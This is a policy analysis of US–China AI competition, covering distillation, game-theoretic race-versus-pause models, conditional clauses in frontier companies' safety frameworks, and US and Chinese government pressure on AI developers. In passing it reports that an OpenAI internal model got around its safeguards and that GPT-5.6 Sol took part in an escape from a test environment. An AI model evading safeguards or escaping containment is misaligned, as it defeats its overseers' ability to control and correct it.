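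Sources still disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies catch up. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. DeepSeek's researchers guessed that the gap could widen to nine months if the Americans shut distillation off completely. If the gap stopped widening there, Chinese companies would be further behind but could still keep pace by other means.

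American officials who blame distillation for Chinese progress are implying, perhaps unintentionally, that an American slowdown would give up little of the lead. The more Chinese progress depends on American models, the more a slowdown at home also slows China. Blocking distillation would help a domestic deal even more. In the illustrative case, the rival's speed would fall to 0.4, so the lead would grow even with the home companies at half speed. Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much more aggressively since September, Parekh reports. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that abilities gained through distillation might not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But if the two people who spoke to Reuters are right, r stays close to 1 and the deal would be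 short.

### Three ways a domestic deal breaks

A company may leave the agreement, saying that China is catching up, and start racing again. Estimates of the lead over China range from weeks to most of a year, so the company with the most pessimistic estimate in effect decides how long the agreement lasts. That company also gains by leaving first, so the others can't easily tell whether it is frightened or just looking for an excuse.

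If companies know when a deal will end, it could break down sooner. In a prisoner's dilemma, if everyone expects the deal to end in month 12, nobody has a reason to hold back in month 12, so nobody has a reason to hold back in month 11 either, and so on back to the first month. In an assurance game, each company prefers to hold back as long as the others do, so a deal with an end date can last until that date.

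The government might override a deal that the companies would otherwise keep, by ordering or pressing them to speed up. Officials would probably act well before the lead reached zero, since a government that fears falling behind wants a margin. If it insists on staying three months ahead, a six-month lead can shrink by only three months, so the deal lasts six months against a rival at full speed, or 15 months against the imitator. This fear extends beyond hawks. Amodei has written that he agrees with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

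A deal that the companies and the president both want can still fail at home if it also needs the consent of a court, Congress, shareholders or voters, and one of them refuses. This is Putnam's involuntary defection, applied to an agreement among companies instead of a treaty. The chatbot subscribers who sued in September could end a deal this way even if Chinese models stopped improving. The rival still matters, because "China is catching up" is a good argument to make to an undecided legislator.

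From Beijing all three look the same: American models start to improve faster again.

### Does the race between states punish restraint at all?

So far, companies at home have treated losing their lead over foreign rivals as the point at which they can no longer accept restraint. This assumes that falling behind is ruinous. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei argues that Chinese projects would take the safety risks American companies are trying to avoid, and that even if those projects avoided disaster, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

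Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but he thinks the rest of Amodei's argument leaves out steps. He notes that drones need minerals, factories and engineers as well as a good model. He also objects that Amodei warns advanced AI may escape human control, but treats the same systems as obedient weapons when discussing China. Finally, a huge American lead could convince Beijing that its chance to act was running out, and so provoke the conflict the lead was meant to prevent.

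*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the strongest assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. Under these assumptions, it argues, a race raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. War becomes more likely because a state that expects its rival to win a decisive advantage has a strong reason to stop it by force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on this work, adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, much like the assurance game between companies.

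Their argument depends on governments believing that the danger is real. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quantifies how strong that belief has to be.

In one model, two states each choose once, to race or to pause. A pause is temporary, so one of them still wins in the end, and wins safely. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI, which ruins both states. The 15 percent comes from surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, losing safely is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. So C is how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat, measured as a multiple of the gap between victory and defeat. For someone who thinks that losing to China would be as bad as losing control of AI, C is 0.

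The paper's formulas give these results when the winner takes everything and both states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible:

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no leader) | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | C above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | C above 4.3 |
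| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

When C is near 0, meaning a catastrophe is not much worse than defeat, both states race regardless of who leads or by how much. The view that falling behind is ruinous is at least consistent, but it depends on that assumption. Two evenly matched states that both put C at 3 would each pause if they trusted the other to do the same.

A state with a large lead can benefit from restraint even if its rival keeps racing. If C is 2 and the leader pauses, the follower's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent, but the leader still does better than it would by racing, which would carry a high chance of a win that ends in disaster. The authors call this situation, in which the follower exploits the leader's restraint, "subversion". Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also helps. If two level states are less sure that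 it is, so that a small advantage counts for less, the lower cutoff falls from 1.6 to about 0.8 and the upper one from 8.9 to about 2.2.

The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the model lets the states choose only once, and only between racing and stopping completely. Pacing falls between the two, and the authors suspect it would be rational only in very specific circumstances. The model also gives both governments the same C. If the American government put C at 5 and the Chinese government put it at 0.5, with neither ahead, China would race whatever the United States did, and the United States would then race too.

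The paper argues that perceived C is rising, citing the 2023 open letter, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and Britain's summit at Bletchley Park. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, but the result holds only if both players are worried.

### What happened when people played the race

Before 2026, the closest thing to a test of these arguments was Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play governments, chiefly the United States and China, and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. Three senior facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. An outside expert then interviewed them about recurring patterns, and they published their answers in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher,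 Avin and colleagues, 2024).

In the games, companies usually sided with their own governments, forming two opposing blocs. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Players rarely cooperated unless a government imposed it, either by nationalizing companies, which was easier in China, or by partnering with them, which was easier in the United States. Even when players had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they found trust difficult and often deceived one another. Theft of models and algorithms was among the most common events across all the games. The losing bloc often used military force to keep the winner from deploying its AI.

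American elections also disrupted long-term strategy, and the facilitators found the Chinese teams generally more consistent about reducing risk. This fits Putnam's theory, in which the American leader is more likely to lose consent at home.

This is weak evidence about how real governments would behave, because it consists of three people's recollections, the players had no companies or countries to lose, and the designers built the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. The blocs might have formed partly because the game starts with a race. Still, the players broke their agreements in ways that the two-state model can't represent, since it has no companies, elections or spies.

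The facilitators also grew more willing to accept China getting there first if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* such a guarantee would shrink the winner's advantage. If a safe defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, two evenly matched states can settle on a mutual pause once C reaches about 0.8, half the value needed when the winner gets everything.

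## What do companies' own safety rules say about rivals who do not hold back?

Frontier AI companies have published safety frameworks that commit them to certain tests and safeguards before they train or release a model. Several of these frameworks include clauses that make the company's restraint depend on what its competitors do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures, according to the wording quoted by PC Gamer. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that a catastrophe was near. Anthropic promised to consult governments before using the exception.

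Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. The 2023 version had allowed such an exception only in response to a rogue state, while the 2025 version also allowed it in response to an American competitor.

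In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the commitment to pause. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he thought breaking them openly was more honest than doing so silently later.

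### What Anthropic promises now

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix contains its promises about competitors. The two that can require a delay concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

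The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary. Separately, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

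| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic is close to a highly capable model | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is no longer significant |
| Competitors are close too, and all have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| Competitors are close too, and at least one lacks strong safety measures | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell which of these is true | Use its best judgment |

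The third row covers a rival who does not hold back. Anthropic can still pause in that case, and it writes that it would strongly consider doing so, but nobody can enforce this.

The wording covers rivals in any country. If one Chinese company reached this level without a convincing safety case, the second promise would lapse even if every American company had one. Doubt also makes restraint less likely, because both promises apply only when there is clear or strong evidence. There is usually doubt, because analysts disagree widely about the lead over China.

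A foreign rival also makes the industry-wide recommendations more demanding. Anthropic thinks that developers at this threshold should protect their models against the most capable thieves outside any credible safety regime, but that companies inside such a regime need not guard against one another. So if the Chinese state stays outside a deal, a careful company should have stronger security, but Anthropic may also be released from its promise to wait until that security is in place.

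The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve Anthropic's risk assessments. If an assessment relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make Anthropic's contribution to risk small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps to choose the board, must also approve it. When Anthropic uses this argument and thinks the industry's overall risk is high, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and governments. It may redact parts of the public version. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so partners in a domestic deal might learn quite late that it had cited a rival.

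The definitions began to matter in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model did not cross the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), called it plausible that models from July had already crossed it. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR still leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

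If Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model, its first promise depends on whether it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. With OpenAI so close, Anthropic would find that hard to claim, even leaving China aside.

### Other companies' clauses

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's leaders make the decision, with advice from an internal safety group. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

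The clause on "another frontier AI developer" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers Chinese as well as American developers, but only if they release a model. A secret model in a rival's laboratory, which would worry a government most, does not count. OpenAI has since published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union, but still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

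Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company warned that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not specify in that clause what would trigger a change, or commit to announcing one.

Meta's framework from the same month had no such clause, but one of its definitions could have the same effect. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" certain catastrophic attacks if it could not reduce the danger. Once a Chinese model that anyone can download enables the same attack, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it, so the promise might not apply.

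### Does a lone pause just hand over the lead?

The case for conditional clauses is that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone. Anthropic's policy argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research, though it says this has not happened yet. In a later appeal for a joint pause, Anthropic conceded that stopping alone would be easier but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

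Conditional promises also suit the assurance game, in which each company will hold back if the others do. With a clause like Anthropic's second promise, a company assures competitors that it will return their caution. But the clause doesn't get anyone to go first. If every company had that clause and none had strong safety measures, none would be obliged to hold back.

Companies have since slowed down even though no clause required them to. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around its safeguards. On November 30, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January, and said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) covers both delays. Anthropic had amended its policy in April to make clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate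 (Anthropic, 2026).

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that when the company delayed the model by about six weeks, its shares rose about 7 percent at the next opening. One morning's trading after such a short delay is weak evidence of what would happen if a rival were about to overtake Anthropic.

The announcement also gives an idea of how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can afford alone. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on better ones. Amodei wants lawmakers to consider a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company builds three such models a year and its research stands still during each wait. The 14-day version would cost it six weeks a year. The 90-day version would cost nearly nine months, which is more than the seven months by which Chinese models have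 trailed on average. (Both figures are too high, because researchers can keep working with the previous model.)

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also argues that good practices spread, because companies become much more interested in a safety practice when a recruit turns them down and cites it as the reason for choosing Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set such examples, which induces others to race too, and that a company can also set them from second place.

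### One foreign release, three American companies

The main argument against conditional clauses is that one company's exception can trigger the next company's. Suppose three American companies each promise to test every new model for 12 weeks before release, unless a rival tests less. After only two weeks of testing, a Chinese developer then releases a model that is good at hacking.

Company A's rules let it respond to foreign rivals, so after the Chinese release it cuts its testing to two weeks and announces the change. B's rules let it respond only to American rivals, so it can't cut its testing because of the Chinese release, but it can because of A's announcement. C's rules let it cut its testing only after both of its American rivals have, so it goes last. All three companies now test for two weeks, and none has broken its rules.

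The Chinese developer then returns to 12 weeks. Nothing changes in the United States, because A can cite B, B can cite A, and C can cite both.

A condition like OpenAI's would also require each company to stay more protective than any rival it cites. If that means testing for at least one week longer, A cuts to three weeks, B to four and C to five. When the Chinese developer returns to 12 weeks, A has nobody laxer to cite, so it has to lengthen its tests. Whichever company then has the shortest tests has to lengthen its own, and so on until all three are back at 12.

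| Rule | Before | After the Chinese release | After the Chinese developer returns to 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| May match a laxer rival | A 12, B 12, C 12 | A 2, B 2, C 2 | A 2, B 2, C 2 |
| Must test a week longer than any rival cited | A 12, B 12, C 12 | A 3, B 4, C 5 | A 12, B 12, C 12 |

The second rule doesn't prevent the slide, but it limits it and makes it reversible. It works this well only because anyone can count weeks. Companies can't easily compare the strength of their filters or security. If A and B each sincerely believe their own safeguards are stronger, each can keep citing the other as a reason to adjust. The duty to announce adjustments is meant to keep companies honest, but an announcement is also how the next company learns that it may adjust.

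Companies could also use clauses like these to excuse too much. Kimi K3 might well count as a high-risk system released without comparable safeguards, but it scored less than half as high as the top American models in the British and American hacking tests. An American company that loosened its safeguards in response would therefore give attackers something much stronger than they already had. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule this out if the people applying it are strict, but they work for the company that wants to release the model.

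### A ban on sales

Rivalry between states can also lead a company to hold back. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places it does not serve, such as China. It had already refused customers inside China, but Chinese firms could still buy through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic explained that Chinese law can force companies to share data with the intelligence services, and that such customers could help the Chinese military or use distillation to build competing models. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars.

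Anthropic did not make this ban conditional on what OpenAI or Google did. Acting alone was easier here than it would be with a pause, because a pause gives rivals time to catch up, while a sales ban costs money but denies them something useful. The ban can lower the rival's speed, r, in the earlier formula, but it does not change the home companies' speed, s, or make Anthropic's models safer. A banned customer can still buy from another American company or use a Chinese model. The ban is also hard to enforce. The Chinese companies that Anthropic later accused of distillation had still managed to reach its models.

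## How does the US government push its AI companies to speed up or slow down?

Anthropic's ban could stop only Anthropic's own sales. The federal government can restrict every American developer at once, or help them all go faster. The Trump administration has done both, sometimes to the same company within a few months.

### Pressure to go faster

The Trump administration subtitled its summer 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) contrasts this with the Biden administration's view that America could lead the race but would not necessarily win it. A country that expects the race to go on indefinitely has reason to manage its dangers, but if the race has an end and the winner will dominate the world, any delay could mean losing.

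The plan calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of AI infrastructure, less state regulation and quicker government purchases of AI, especially by the military, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Permits and electricity probably matter most for speed, because a developer can't train a model that its data centers can't power. Faster permits don't oblige any company to build, but every company can get them, so one that wanted to hold back would see its rivals' capacity grow sooner.

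Government contracts matter less for speed. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, Transformer reports, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Pentagon contracts are too small to set the pace of frontier training, but they can affect which uses a company allows.

In February 2026, Anthropic would not let the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Talks broke down, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The order did not change how fast Anthropic trained models, but it cost the company federal business that a competitor with looser terms could take. In June, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to restrict the department's use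 of AI in lethal strikes and to set guardrails for autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*. If limits like these were law, no company would lose business by insisting on them.

Some politicians have also tried to speed companies up by overriding state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Its backers warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China, but the ban never became law. California passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, the same year, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how the state carries it out will affect AI rules elsewhere in the country and abroad.

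Later proposals were milder. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a three-year override of state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September a Senate draft still combined an override with a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Supporters can argue for an override without citing China. When Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July, one supporter praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a patchwork of fifty states' rules, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

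### Pressure to hold back

When the administration has restrained AI companies, it has mostly done so without a law written for the purpose. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities. The office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, called this an awkward use of the law. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shutdown lasted several weeks. The models went offline for Americans too, presumably because export law governs what foreigners may have, and a company that sells to almost anyone online can hardly guarantee that none of its users are foreigners.

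Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those that led to the Anthropic restrictions. OpenAI had to delay the full release and split the model into restricted tiers. Nolan describes an administration that restricted some models and released others with few rules and little transparency. She also cites experts who say the companies instead want neutral guidance that binds all of them at once and lets someone verify that a slowdown is real.

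These measures limited who could use the models but did not restrict their development. They could not have prevented the July escape from OpenAI's test environment, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took part, because the escape happened during the company's own testing.

The government also restrains models in secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. A delay can't reassure rivals who never hear about it, so secrecy reduces the benefit of slowing down.

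### The cryptography request

Later in 2026 the government went further and asked companies to stop a line of research. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

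The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei writes that it's unclear whether all the companies complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to crack encryption.

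On December 5 the two companies published a joint statement that also cited foreign competitors, but as a reason to continue. "American labs are not the only research labs", Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote. They repeated an argument by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods. They also promised to move their own systems to newer encryption, which the weaknesses don't affect, by the first half of 2027. They had planned to do so several years later, as Ma (2026) notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

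The strength of each side's argument depends on how China would get the result. If China could get it only by stealing it, the surest protection is not to produce it. If Chinese researchers would soon find it themselves, a pause at home only delays defenders. How long a domestic deal can last also depends on how China would get the result. The companies chose to compromise by continuing to test while making the results harder to steal.

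### Who made the race argument?

American officials who tell AI companies to hurry usually cite China, and Transformer shows that the companies have encouraged this argument for years. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI means artificial general intelligence) and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies like facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors.

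In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the White House's AI Action Plan, and used the rivalry to argue for more data centers, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules.

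People have also used the argument to support opposite policies. Amodei cites the race as a reason to keep advanced chips from China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

Transformer also argues that Beijing isn't running the race that Washington imagines. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, and the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, as a state-led AGI project would require. The talk of a race has also caused the backlash in China that Putnam warned of. One Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference said that the Action Plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who argue for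 safety guardrails.

Others think the rivalry is real regardless of who benefits from talking about it, and there is good evidence for that too. Werbach quotes Xi Jinping urging China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, and notes that China's AI+ policy describes AI as "a new focus of international competition". The Chinese government can want better models than America's without believing in superintelligence. Since Transformer published its account in the spring of 2026, Kimi K3 and the American accusations of distillation have added to the evidence of a rivalry.

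Transformer accepts that some people who warn of a race are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, financed some of the think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's chip policy. The article criticizes its own funder's influence, so it is at least not simple advocacy.

There is strong evidence of economic and military competition with China but weak evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence. If China is mainly competing to put AI into factories and products, slower frontier AI development would harm the United States less than AI companies suggest when they lobby. Officials can't rely on the companies alone to learn China's main aim, because the companies know more about the frontier than officials do and benefit if officials are frightened.

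### The regulation sacrifice

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* assumes for the sake of argument that America is in an AI race, and asks whether giving up safety rules would help it win. It uses the term "regulation sacrifice" for the belief that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. The article argues that this belief rests on three false premises.

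One premise of the case for deregulation is that extra speed gives the US a lasting lead. The article disputes this because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. It argues that the country would give up safety permanently for an advantage that disappears in months. The best reply is that a gap in test scores doesn't measure a lead in time, and that even a lead of seven months, the average Epoch AI found, could matter a great deal if AI systems start to build their successors. But this doesn't show that deregulation lengthens the lead. American AI policy changed sharply in January 2025, and Chinese developers have still kept up.

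The idea of a sacrifice also assumes that regulation slows companies down a lot. By the earlier formula, if American companies have a seven-month lead and their rival moves at full speed, a rule that slows the American companies by 5 percent would erase the lead in 140 months, or more than eleven years. A 20 percent slowdown would erase it in 35 months, and a 50 percent slowdown in 14.

The article argues that regulation would do AI companies little harm. It cites research on environmental rules, which generally finds small effects on competitiveness, and says that pollution standards created Tesla and BYD rather than destroying the car industry. But those standards were not meant to slow down car design, whereas a pacing rule only works if it slows down AI development. Audits and incident reports may well be only a small burden on a company, so the article makes a better case for oversight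 than for a slowdown.

The article also disputes the remaining premise, that racing without safeguards makes the country safer, using time horizons from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. It argues that deregulation leaves the country open to cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation in the near term, later spreads the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually leads to AI systems that nobody can control.

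A defender of speed can answer that American rules won't remove dangerous Chinese models from the internet, and that strong American models help with defense. For example, American companies found the cryptography weaknesses and warned the government in time to change its encryption. But that warning depended on companies testing their models and reporting what they found, which safety rules would require. Speed can also give Chinese companies better American models and algorithms to steal, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier*.

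The premise is therefore a weak argument against testing and reporting rules, but a stronger one against a long American pause during which Chinese developers made progress on their own.

### Who can grant or refuse consent now?

The president can restrain AI companies without Congress, as he did in the summer of 2026, but he can also lift the restrictions whenever he likes. In mid-September Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But two weeks later he and the companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments.

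The NSA has gained the most influence of any agency. VandeHei considers it the only one with the skill and staff to attack the top models in tests and to handle a sudden encryption crisis. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA, to head his AI task force, and VandeHei thinks the agency's hidden role almost certainly influenced that choice. The main bills in Congress would instead have the Commerce Department regulate AI.

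In September, Congress agreed on little about AI, as Nix (2026) reported in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*. In November the Democrats won both houses. When they take control in January 2027, they will decide which bills get hearings and votes, but a bill will still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Companies also bring proposals to lawmakers. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill that already had sponsors from both parties, and thought the draft might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

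Voters seem willing to accept a good deal of restraint on AI. The Office of Rep. Lieu cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent, including majorities of both parties, wanted the law to guarantee that companies can shut their models down. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites another poll, which found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. People might answer differently if the question mentioned a Chinese lead, which opponents of a slowdown would bring up in any public debate.

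Three bills on frontier AI are now the main candidates. All of them would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they demand:

| Bill | Sponsors | Main duties | Where officials could make allowance for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Evaluation by independent organizations, with no binding federal safety standards | The decision to block a model |
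| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Evaluation by independent organizations and government approval before release | Each approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards and possible limits on the growth of capabilities | The standards, the limits and each decision to block |

None of the duties that Hashim and colleagues describe in the bills starts, stops or loosens because of what China does. The July text of FRONTIER, posted by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A model that could cause such an incident is equally dangerous whether or not Chinese developers are careful.

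The bills would apply whatever rivals did, whereas several of the companies' own frameworks let a company relax when a rival does. If a Chinese developer cut its testing to two weeks, an American company could not cite that as a reason to ignore SAFE AI's binding standards. An unconditional law would also leave the president with little restraint to offer Beijing in exchange for its own. But Chinese negotiators would have less reason to fear that Congress would refuse to carry out an American promise, since Congress would already have agreed to much of it.

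China could still affect how officials apply the law, as the last column of the table suggests. SAFE AI would let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But CAISI's officials work for the president, and they could raise the limits after an impressive Chinese release. A more modest bill would only have CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves, and the Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*.

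SAFE AI is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. The bill's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028, about four months before the next presidential election.

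## What does restraint by a company mean in China?

The Chinese state can often make AI companies do what it wants, but its tools work much better for some purposes than for others. Its officials can act much faster than Congress, and they have pulled a company's main product from sale within days. Some people conclude that a slowdown would be easier to arrange in China, because one order would bind every developer. Others think a Chinese company's promise to hold back means little, because the same officials could cancel it and carry on without the company. Both views assume that the state can make AI companies do whatever it likes.

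### How the party-state reaches into a company

The Communist Party's rules call for a Party organization in any workplace with at least three Party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. Party committees in technology companies rarely run the business, but they give the Party a presence inside the firm and give executives a way to show loyalty when they are in trouble. In April 2018 regulators permanently closed a popular joke app owned by ByteDance, now one of China's largest AI developers. The next day ByteDance's founder publicly apologized and promised to strengthen Party building and expand the company's team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

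The state also takes small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In April 2021 a state-owned entity linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The other two directors can outvote the state's appointee but can hardly hide a decision from them. The idea no longer looks unique to China, since Zhang (2026), in *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI*, notes that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake.

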